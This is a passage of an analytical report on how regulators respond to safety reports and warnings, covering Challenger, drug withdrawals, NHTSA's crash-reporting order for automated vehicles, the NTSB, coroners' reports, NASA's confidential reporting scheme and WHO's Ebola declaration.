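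The burden of proof mattered because no one could show either that the seals would hold at 26°F or that they would fail. With so much at stake, even weak evidence was enough to justify a short delay. If waiting a day was a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, an added risk of 0.1% would justify it. NASA's managers did have one reasonable reply. The booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that the proposed limit might rule out launches until April, so in his view agreeing to it meant a delay of several months.

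Thiokol's engineers could also have made a stronger case from their data. They compared two flights on which gas had leaked past a seal, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, and someone at the meeting remarked that leaks evidently happened in warm weather too. The engineers left out the flights without damage, the same mistake made in inquiries that study only failures. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later included those flights and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage. This comparison would have answered the objection about warm weather, though it would not have proved that the joint would fail.

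### Vaughan and the normalisation of deviance

NASA had been flying with damaged seals for years. After one flight in 1985, it placed a formal constraint on launches, which Mulloy waived six times in a row before the Challenger disaster. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, explained this pattern in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) as the "normalisation of deviance". The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the seals. When it did, engineers and managers studied the damage, decided there was enough margin, and accepted damage of that size. Slightly worse damage then looked like a small step from what they had already accepted. Vaughan argued that the managers were mostly following NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with lives.

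Each safe landing made earlier concerns look like false alarms, although it was only weak evidence of safety. Even if a joint had a 1 in 20 chance of failing on every flight, the shuttle would have had about a 29% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. Boisjoly's testimony supports Vaughan's account, because he said test results had made him comfortable with continuing to fly under normal conditions. He was asking NASA not to launch below a temperature limit that nobody had set before.

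Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had substituted culture for power as an explanation. In his view, managers under pressure to launch overrode engineers who had told them it was dangerous. The half-hour at Thiokol supports him. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching, so the engineers had not come to accept this risk, and the managers stopped asking their opinion. Vaughan's theory better explains why the shuttle was still flying with those joints in January 1986, while Perrow's better explains why Thiokol withdrew its objection that night. More thorough reports might interrupt a gradual decline in standards, but Thiokol's managers already had their engineers' report.

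### Expertise, workload, dependence and personal cost

The SEC, the FAA and NASA all had the power to act, so that power is clearly not enough to ensure that officials act on complaints. These cases are well known only because they ended in disaster, so they can't be used to estimate how often agencies with such powers fail. The routine records of recall agencies are better suited to that. The cases are more useful for comparing what held officials back.

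Lack of expertise fits the Madoff case best. Some inquiries relied on junior staff who did not understand options, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. Kotz found that private firms had seen the same warning signs and declined to invest, although they could not compel Madoff to produce anything. They may have been more skilled, but their decision was also easier, because investors can act on a suspicion without having to build a case as SEC lawyers do. Lack of expertise explains much less about the other two cases, since FAA specialists had quantified the danger and Thiokol's engineers had correctly identified the part that would fail.

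Workload also mattered most at the SEC, whose examiners said they didn't request data partly because of the time needed to review it. The FAA had more than four months between the crashes and finished its estimate in the first five weeks. NASA and Thiokol had only an evening, but they had set that deadline themselves and could have postponed it.

Kotz found no evidence that personal or financial ties to Madoff influenced the SEC's inquiries. But the staff relied on Madoff for records and explanations, and accepted what he gave them. The FAA depended more heavily on Boeing, delegating much of the certification of aircraft to the company's own employees. The House committee's Democratic staff called the result regulatory capture. An investigation under a Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee also concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA tests of pilots' reactions,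 though these took place after the groundings. Thiokol, by contrast, depended on NASA as a customer and so had reason to please it.

The risks to officials' own careers are harder to establish, because officials seldom record that they are protecting themselves. A junior examiner who wrongly accused Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, would have been in trouble at once. The Washington Times (2009) reported Kotz's testimony that junior and mid-level investigators were "too trusting" of Madoff and got too little support from supervisors when they had doubts. The punishment for missing the fraud was light, as the SEC eventually disciplined eight employees and dismissed none. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had argued against launching. The company reassigned him after he testified about it, and reinstated him only under pressure from Congress.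 Foreign regulators risked less than the FAA by grounding the 737 MAX, because Boeing was not based in their countries.

Fear of acting wrongly can explain why officials avoided drastic steps such as accusing Madoff or grounding a fleet, but it explains less convincingly why they skipped steps that took almost no effort. The SEC's examiners could have sent the letter they had drafted, and Reinartz could have telephoned Aldrich. They may have felt sure of the answer already, and they may also have seen that asking would oblige them to deal with the reply. Kotz proposed removing the choice by requiring examiners to check a sample of trades with an outside party whenever a complaint specifically alleged fraud.

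## Reporting systems whose receiver can order a withdrawal or recall

Medicines regulators and road-safety regulators receive thousands of reports a year and can force a product off the market. Researchers can use their files to estimate how long the regulators take to act and what evidence comes before they do.

### From a side effect to a signal

Trials of a new medicine usually involve a few thousand people, so a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 tends to appear only after doctors have begun to prescribe the drug widely. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected reactions. In Britain and the United States, reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients, but manufacturers must report the suspected reactions they hear about. In the United States, manufacturers have 15 days to report a reaction that is serious and not mentioned on the drug's label.

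Agencies receive too many reports to find patterns by reading alone, so they use software to compare drugs. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. In an invented example, an agency has 200 reports about a new painkiller, of which ten (5%) describe liver failure. Of 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 1,000 (1%) do. The ratio is 5% divided by 1%, or 5. By a widely used rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 is a signal, meaning a possible link that deserves investigation, if it is based on three or more reports and passes a statistical test.

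The ratio does not measure risk, because nobody has counted the patients who took the painkiller without harm. Publicity can also raise it. If a newspaper story prompts doctors to report 20 more cases of liver failure, the share rises from 5% to about 14%, although the drug is no more dangerous. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported across 37 studies.

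Assessors then read the individual reports to check whether the reaction began soon after the first dose, stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and came back when the patient took it again. They also look for duplicates, since a doctor and a manufacturer may both have reported the same reaction.

If the link between a drug and a reported harm looks real, a regulator can require a warning on the label, tell doctors not to prescribe the drug to certain patients, or suspend its licence. Withdrawal is rare. According to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, about 5% to 7% of drugs with an alert later left the market, after several alerts. Nearly half had their official product information changed instead.

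### How long withdrawals take

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers prescription medicines that a regulator or manufacturer withdrew because of suspected side effects, identified from regulators' websites, World Health Organization lists and reference books. Nearly all of the 462 withdrawals were between 1953 and 2013. For 330 of the products (71%), the best evidence available before the first withdrawal consisted of case reports, which describe one or a few patients and have no comparison group. Only 33 (7%) had evidence of harm from a randomised trial or a systematic review.

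Individual reports can therefore be enough to end a product's sale. Their importance seems to be declining. They supported 85% of withdrawals among drugs launched in the 1950s and 35% among those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the later group contains only 26 drugs. These figures cover the evidence that reviewers could find decades later, and officials may also have seen unpublished company data.

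The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal in any country was six years. A quarter of the products took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960 the median was three years.

Even reports of deaths often don't lead to quick withdrawals. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 left the market within a year of the first reported death, but 38 took more than two years. Drugs that killed through overdose took 13 years on average to be withdrawn, compared with four for drugs that killed at normal doses, perhaps because officials could blame an overdose on the patient.

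Much of this delay may have passed before any regulator knew of a problem. About three-quarters of the published reports of deaths came from physicians, and someone reported the deaths to a regulatory agency in only 17 of the 95 cases. These studies often measure the delay from the publication of a medical journal article, so it includes the time officials took to notice the article as well as the time they took to decide.

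Deaths came to light sooner for newer drugs, but the time from first death to withdrawal did not shorten over 60 years. The actual trend is worse than this result suggests, because the study included only drugs withdrawn by 2013. A drug launched in 2000 could show a delay of 13 years at most, while one launched in 1960 could show 50. That limit alone should have made newer drugs appear to leave the market faster. Faster reporting evidently did not speed up decisions by itself, though officials may have a fair excuse, since an earlier first report comes when fewer patients have taken the drug and the evidence is thinner.

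Countries also reached different decisions about the same drugs. Only 43 of the 462 products left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in a single country. The first reported death from metamizole, a painkiller, was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, and Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. Some other countries kept it on sale with a changed label. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, left the British market in 1997 after deaths from liver damage. The American regulator required closer liver monitoring and allowed the drug to stay on sale until 2000.

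Such differences need not be mistakes. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that a reaction may be more common in some populations, and that a poor country may have no affordable alternative to a risky drug. In their 2016 study, they found significantly fewer withdrawals per country in Africa than elsewhere, and cited an estimate that only 4% of African countries had even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety. They assumed that a product withdrawn in one country should have been withdrawn across the continent, so they may have counted some countries as failing to withdraw drugs that nobody sold there.

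Both studies start from withdrawals, so they omit any drug that attracted hundreds of accurate reports and stayed on sale. They therefore can't show how often regulators ignore accurate reports. The Spanish figures include drugs that stayed on sale, but only those that were the subject of an alert, and most reports never lead to one.

The studies also don't separate justified withdrawals from false alarms. The American maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, stopped selling it in 1983 while facing lawsuits over birth defects. Later research did not support the link, and the US regulator approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Pregnant women had gone 30 years without an approved treatment, and nobody filed a report about that harm.

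### The Standing General Order

The longest record of compulsory incident reporting for AI comes from automated driving in the United States. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls of unsafe vehicles, issued a Standing General Order that required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The number is now 106.

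The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 systems. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all of the driving, at least on certain roads or in certain weather. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to keep watching the road. A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so makers can't leave out crashes in which the software handed control back at the last moment.

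NHTSA has amended Standing General Order 2021-01 three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive changes. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) covers the second. The third, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), contains the rules now in force.

| In force from | Deadline for the most serious crashes | Deadline for other reportable crashes |
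|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | One day | Monthly, for automated driving systems only |
| May 2023 | One day if someone died or went to hospital, or if the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days if an air bag opened or a vehicle needed towing; monthly for other crashes of automated driving systems |
| June 2025 | Five days | Monthly, for automated driving systems only, and only above certain thresholds of damage or involvement |

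A company has to report an alleged crash even if it has not verified the allegation, and a newspaper article is enough to trigger the reporting deadline. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, but it faces no penalty for reporting too much. Takáts's model of banks predicts a very large number of useless reports under these conditions.

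NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) that it often received reports of the same crash from several companies, and that the duplicates had little value and sometimes caused confusion. It now requires a second report only from a company that has different information. It also dropped the one-day reporting deadline because its staff often did not follow up for several days.

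But sorting the reports takes less effort than the model implies. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates, and assumes that an analyst can handle three-quarters of them in 15 minutes each and the rest in two hours each. That totals 6,582 hours, the work of about four people.

That forecast may be too high. It includes about 5,400 crashes a year involving automated driving systems. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* gives NHTSA's monthly counts for 2026 as 118 in January, 88 in February and 31 in March. The March count may have been incomplete, but even at January's rate there would be only about 1,400 a year. NHTSA's *Summary Report Standing General Order ADS* (2022) counted 130 such crashes in the order's first ten and a half months.

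Readers cannot rank companies' safety by the number of crashes they report, because NHTSA does not collect the distance each fleet drives. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that a maker whose cars transmit crash data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. A careful company can therefore look more dangerous than a careless one because it learns of more of its crashes.

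Some reports have clearly led to action. The 2022 summary describes a prototype's crash that NHTSA learned of through the order and that led to a software recall. The company was Pony.ai, and the recall covered three vehicles. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber, after 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas since the start of December, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Together, these small crashes revealed a pattern that no single report would have established, in which the cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow down behind them, or hit stationary objects.

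NHTSA has not published how many investigations and recalls began with such reports. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says reports on Level 2 systems have informed "numerous" investigations. Recalls by one company are easier to count. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made its fourth recall in two years in December 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. It has made at least three more since.

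### Tesla's Autopilot

A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, died in May 2016 when his car drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway. NHTSA investigated and closed the case the following January without finding a defect. It opened a new investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot or a similar feature had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The General Order was then less than seven weeks old, so it can't have been the original source of most of those reports.

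The investigators had to decide whether the fault lay with Autopilot or with inattentive drivers. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road, so each additional crash could look like another driver ignoring the instructions. NHTSA changed the question by asking whether the system did enough to keep drivers attentive. If a company can foresee that drivers will misuse a system, the misuse may be evidence of a design defect.

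NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault, and found patterns in the remaining 467. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, long enough for an attentive driver to react. At least 13 fatal crashes involved apparent misuse that Tesla could have foreseen.

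In December 2023, after several meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled just over two million vehicles, almost every car it had sold in the United States. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation, and NHTSA never had to issue an order. Manufacturers nearly always recall a vehicle before the agency orders them to, so the official label "voluntary" is little help in judging how much the agency's power to order one contributed.

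The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks on drivers. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and immediately opened another into whether the update worked. It was concerned about crashes in updated cars, 20 of which it soon listed, and that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. On the scale of official action, the recall belongs with binding orders because of the pressure behind it, though it may have changed very little for drivers who had switched off the new setting.

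The recall came 28 months after the second investigation opened and more than seven years after the first death. The General Order probably helped NHTSA compile its record of 956 crashes, but that record was incomplete. According to NHTSA's closing report, Tesla mostly received data from crashes in which air bags or similar devices deployed, and air bags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that American police record.

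### An incomplete account from Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misjudged the kind of collision, so it then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise staff met federal and state officials the next day. They did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew of it, according to an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The staff had planned to show a video rather than describe the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some of the meetings. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the General Order also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that the staff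 had intended to deceive anyone. That last conclusion deserves some caution because Cruise commissioned the inquiry.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and recalled 950 vehicles in November.

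Cruise's fines were small and came long after it had lost its permits and its chief executive. It paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Unlike a typical bank in Takáts's model, which reports on its customers, a company under the General Order reports on itself. It may lose the right to operate if it reports honestly, so a fine of a few million dollars may be too small to make it do so. Cruise's omission did it more harm than such a fine because officials could obtain a video of the event. This fits the argument that a sender has more to fear from lying about a past event than about a future one. The case doesn't show that Cruise would have kept its permits if it had been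 frank, since the DMV also objected to how the car had behaved.

Officials could have learned of this crash without the duty to report, because police and firefighters responded to it and the press covered it within hours. The duty mattered mainly because it gave NHTSA a specific written account to compare with the video, and a legal basis for a penalty when the two did not match.

### Waymo and the school buses

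American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In the autumn of 2025 a news outlet reported that a Waymo robotaxi had driven past one, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, then listed 19 such incidents since the start of the school year, including one in which a pupil was still crossing the road.

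The General Order did not require Waymo to report any of this to NHTSA, because the order covers only crashes and Waymo said its cars had not hit anyone. The school district's evidence was useful corroboration because it did not come from the company.

According to Waymo's recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software was designed to avoid blocking buses. As a result, it could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive on. Waymo updated the software by 17 November and announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December, about two months after the investigation opened.

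After a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, the company restricted its service the same day and began a recall of 3,791 vehicles four days later (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026). Tesla's recall took 14 times as long. Waymo owns its cars and can update them all remotely without having to persuade customers, so a recall takes little effort and weaker evidence is enough to justify one.

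A fast recall can still fail to fix the problem. In May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company suspended its service in Dallas and five other cities. The Austin district counted at least five more school-bus violations after the software update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the school-bus recall, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. If so, the worst of the problem may have ended eight months before the inquiry began.

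California acted that same month on a different fault. Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and the DMV barred them from the state's freeways. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed a recall, although it knew of no collisions or injuries from cars entering closed freeway lanes. The DMV could restrict one type of road and leave the rest of the service running. This gave officials a limited but meaningful way to respond to a near miss, as the first evacuation zone around Pinatubo had.

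### Reports that led nowhere, and crashes without a duty to report

In 2026 NHTSA refused to make companies report near misses, saying this would increase their burden. It said it also relies on public complaints and the press, which is how it learned of the school buses. These sources work for large, visible vehicles in cities full of cameras, but less well for a fault that only the company's own data would reveal.

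The published crash files also reveal little about how often NHTSA ignores a report that it should have acted on. The agency adds five fields to each record, which identify and date the report and link it to others about the same crash or vehicle, but none records what officials did next. NHTSA's estimate that three-quarters of reports need only 15 minutes suggests that most go no further than a first reading, but many of those will describe minor damage, such as a scratched bumper on a robotaxi. To find out how many harmful faults the agency misses, researchers would have to follow a random sample of reports and check which vehicles later turned out to be defective.

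The effect of the duty to report is even harder to measure. The order applied to the whole country from the start, so there is no state without it to compare against, and the number of automated vehicles has grown quickly since. The 2025 amendment offers one possible test. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash in which a car needed towing but no air bag opened, nobody went to hospital, and no pedestrian or cyclist was hit. Because the amendment changed the reporting but not the cars, if NHTSA became slower to investigate faults that mainly cause crashes of this kind, but not other faults, that would be evidence that the reports had sped up its investigations.

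The reporting duty may add less for the worst crashes than its supporters hope. NHTSA says most companies contact it directly as soon as they learn of a particularly noteworthy crash, without waiting to file the report. They might do this even without the order, or they might do it because they know they will have to report the crash within days and want officials to hear about it from them first.

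## Reporting systems whose receiver can only recommend

Tesla recalled two million cars knowing that NHTSA could order it to. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates some of the same crashes, can only recommend changes. If reports are effective because the receiver can give orders, the NTSB should achieve little. Some legislatures have tried to make up for the missing power by requiring recipients of a recommendation to reply.

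### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes to whoever can make them. Congress separated it from the transport department in 1974 because an accident may reveal faults in the department's own rules.

The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* gives the secretary 90 days to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in writing. An order from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) shortens this to 30 days for urgent recommendations. Unless an agency has already done what the NTSB asks, it must promise to adopt the recommendation in full, promise to adopt part of it or an alternative, or explain what prevents it from doing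 so. Agencies can still refuse, but they must meet the NTSB at least quarterly and tell the department's leaders about serious disagreements.

According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed. In 2025 it closed 113 (90%) as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. These figures leave out recommendations that are still open, and closing one usually takes several years. Including the open ones would change the figures for government agencies considerably.

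| Recipient, 2025 | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Still open after an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| NHTSA | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| All transport department bodies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The railroad regulator had a perfect year for recommendation closures, but a journalism centre found that it had acted on just five of 81 NTSB recommendations, according to the trade press article *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

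Some recipients might have made the change anyway, and the NTSB could raise its success rate by asking for less. On the other hand, it counted 356 improvements in 2025 that followed from its work without a formal recommendation, compared with 131 new recommendations. For example, the port authority in New York and New Jersey wrote new rules for loading used vehicles onto ships after a fire that killed two firefighters.

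The response to a collision in Washington suggests that cost strongly affects whether officials follow recommendations. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Five weeks later the NTSB urgently recommended changes to keep helicopters away from aircraft using one of the runways, and the transport secretary acted at once. The final report in January 2026 made 50 recommendations. Six months later, the NTSB complained that the country had made no progress toward closing many of the safety gaps.

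One of the 50 recommendations would require aircraft in busy airspace to carry equipment that shows pilots where other aircraft are. The Senate passed a bill in December 2025 and the House passed a different one the following April, but they had not agreed on a final version by the summer recess (Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*). The NTSB found that the Senate bill included the requirement but the version of the House bill it analysed did not. The FAA can close a helicopter route in a day, while new cockpit equipment costs aircraft owners money and gives them a reason to lobby against it. The first request also came while the crash was still in the news.

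### Half a century of train control

In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The NTSB recommended that the railroad regulator study automatic controls that would stop a train when its crew failed to. It repeated the recommendation in various forms for decades as similar accidents continued. Congress finally required such a system in October 2008, a month after a commuter train passed a red signal in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The railways finished installing it in December 2020. By then the NTSB had investigated more than 150 accidents that it thought the system could have prevented. These accidents killed about 300 people.

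The regulator had a serious argument for its inaction. It estimated that the system would cost about 20 times as much as the accidents it would prevent. Three hundred deaths in 50 years is an average of six a year. If a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, those deaths come to $60 million a year, while installation cost the railways more than $10 billion. Adding injuries and property damage would narrow the gap but not close it.

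The argument also explains why more accidents did not change the regulator's mind. Officials already accepted that crews sometimes miss signals, so they learned little from another collision. Corroboration helps when officials doubt that a danger exists, but here they disputed whether the remedy was worth its cost. A duty to reply could make the regulator state that objection but not drop it. Congress could act without meeting the regulator's cost-benefit test, and it did so when voters were angry.

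### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, and the coroner believes someone should act, she must send a Prevention of Future Deaths report to a person or organisation that may have the power to do so. Recipients include hospitals, prisons, councils and government ministries. They have 56 days to describe what they have done or will do, with a timetable, or to explain why they will do nothing.

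The coroner can do very little after sending a report. The Chief Coroner's *Chapter 16*, a guide for coroners, tells them to identify the danger and leave the remedy to the recipient. If the reply is vague or never arrives, the coroner would exceed her powers by chasing it. She may tell the family that the recipient has broken the law, or forward an inadequate reply to someone else who might find it useful, such as a regulator.

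Estimates of how often recipients reply vary widely. According to Patient Safety Learning, the Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project at King's College London, found that 28% of reports had received no response and another 14% only partial ones. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* found replies to 51% of reports sent to health service bodies, 29% of those to government bodies and 19% of those to professional bodies.

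Some replies to coroners' reports exist but are missing from the official website. *Preventing future deaths from medicines* covers 99 cases, and the website had replies for 28% of them. After the researchers wrote to the recipients, using freedom of information law where they could, they had at least one reply for 70%.

The Chief Coroner now publishes a list of recipients who did not reply to a coroner's report. She called it a "badge of dishonour" when she announced it in September 2024 (Deka Chambers' *Prevention of Future Death Reports*, 2025). The first list covered 25 cases from almost all of 2024. Coroners issued 713 reports that year (Hill Dickinson's *Overview of Chief Coroner’s annual report 2024*), so about 3.5% appear on the list. The true share of unanswered reports is probably higher, because a coroner's office has to notice and confirm each missing reply before it is listed.

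The half-yearly lists since then contain 12, nine and three cases, according to the Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026). The Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for the law on coroners, failed to respond in seven of the first 25 cases and in none of the later ones. Embarrassment may well have led more recipients to respond, although coroners' offices may also have become less diligent about confirming that no response had arrived. The ministry already knew about this kind of pressure, having named late responders in its own *Summary of Rule 43 reports and responses* in 2012.

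Most replies researchers have studied promise or record some action. Coroners sent reports about 29 maternal deaths to 53 organisations, and 16 of the 20 published replies described a change, such as a new policy or more training. The study of medicines found 201 actions taken or proposed in response to 160 concerns. Staff education or training was the most common, with 44, compared with 24 changes to processes and 17 to policies. Training is easy to promise, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it made patients safer.

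Replies about mental health deaths were less encouraging. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* summarises a 2023 study, led by Baker, of 210 such replies. Common faults were generic answers that did not address the coroner's concern, references to existing policies that would not have prevented the death, and attempts to blame another organisation. No official body routinely checks whether recipients keep their promises. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has a working group that tracks the commitments in its own replies, but other recipients do not have to do the same.

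### Confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA then set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were wary of reporting their own errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has run the scheme since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

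Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send roughly 100,000 reports a year to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. At least two analysts read each report. They may phone the reporter for details before removing everything that could identify him or her. NASA cannot punish anyone or change a rule. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

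When a report reveals a hazard, NASA can send an alerting bulletin to the FAA, an airport, a manufacturer or anyone else who could correct it. For less urgent matters, such as a confusing taxiway sign or two navigation points with similar names, NASA sends a "For Your Information" notice. Recipients have no duty to reply.

Some recipients write back to say they have fixed the problem. This is weak evidence that the alerts work, because recipients who have acted have more reason to write than those who have not. The airport manager may also have heard about the sign from local pilots. Nobody seems to have compared hazards that prompted an alert with similar hazards that did not, which would be a much better test.

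The evidence is clearer that reports can accumulate without effect. After the Washington collision, the NTSB reviewed voluntary safety reports and FAA data and found that helicopters near the airport had set off airliners' collision alarms at least once a month between 2011 and 2024. On 85 occasions in just over three years, helicopters and airliners had come within 1,500 feet (460 metres) of each other horizontally and 200 feet (60 metres) vertically. Pilots had described similar encounters to NASA. The FAA had the data and the power to move the helicopter route but left it open until the crash. After the first 737 MAX crash, a pilot had also told NASA that the aircraft's manual was "almost criminally insufficient".

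These examples suggest a drawback of confidentiality, though they can't show how often the FAA ignores such reports. Once NASA has removed the names from a report, officials can't question the person who wrote it if they have doubts, and they have no named complainant to answer to if they ignore it.

### The Ebola emergency of 2014

The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot order a country to open a clinic or keep its borders open. But under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after convening a committee of experts and taking its advice. The declaration comes with recommendations that governments may ignore, so it is an alert (level 3 on the scale of official action).

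| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | WHO announces an outbreak of Ebola, an often fatal virus, in Guinea |
| 31 March | Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity treating patients there, calls its geographical spread unprecedented; a WHO spokesman soon plays this down |
| 21 June | MSF says the epidemic is out of control |
| 25 July | Nigeria confirms that a traveller from Liberia has died of Ebola in Lagos |
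| 8 August | Margaret Chan, the director-general, declares an emergency |

The declaration came 130 days after MSF's first warning. By then, governments had reported about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000 people.

The Associated Press reported in 2015, citing internal emails and documents, that WHO officials had discussed declaring an emergency over Ebola in early June 2014. They worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries, hurt their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO had better reasons to hesitate in the spring, but these were much weaker by late June. All earlier Ebola outbreaks had ended with fewer than 500 cases, and new cases in Guinea fell for a time. Critics had also accused WHO of exaggerating the danger of swine flu in 2009.

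In July 2015 a panel commissioned by WHO and chaired by Barbara Stocking called the delay unjustifiable. It found that experienced staff had warned that the situation was serious, but their warnings either did not reach senior leaders or did not impress them. It also described a hope that diplomacy would be enough to manage the crisis.

The panel found that governments had reasons to wait too. Nearly a quarter of WHO's member states imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. A health minister who expects other countries to cancel flights and trade has good reason to report late or report as few cases as possible. The panel therefore proposed rewards for prompt reporting and penalties for unjustified restrictions. It also wanted a level of alert below a full emergency, which would have made the first step less disruptive, as the small evacuation zone did at Pinatubo.

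A second panel, organised by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, proposed a standing committee protected from political pressure (Moon and colleagues, 2015, *Will Ebola Change the Game?*). Governments elect the director-general of the World Health Organization and fund the organisation, so she has reason to avoid offending them.

An earlier WHO declaration might not have brought help much sooner. The United States announced in September that it would send about 3,000 troops, but by then two American aid workers had caught the disease and cases were rising fast. Either of these could have prompted the decision without the declaration.

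### What a duty to reply changes

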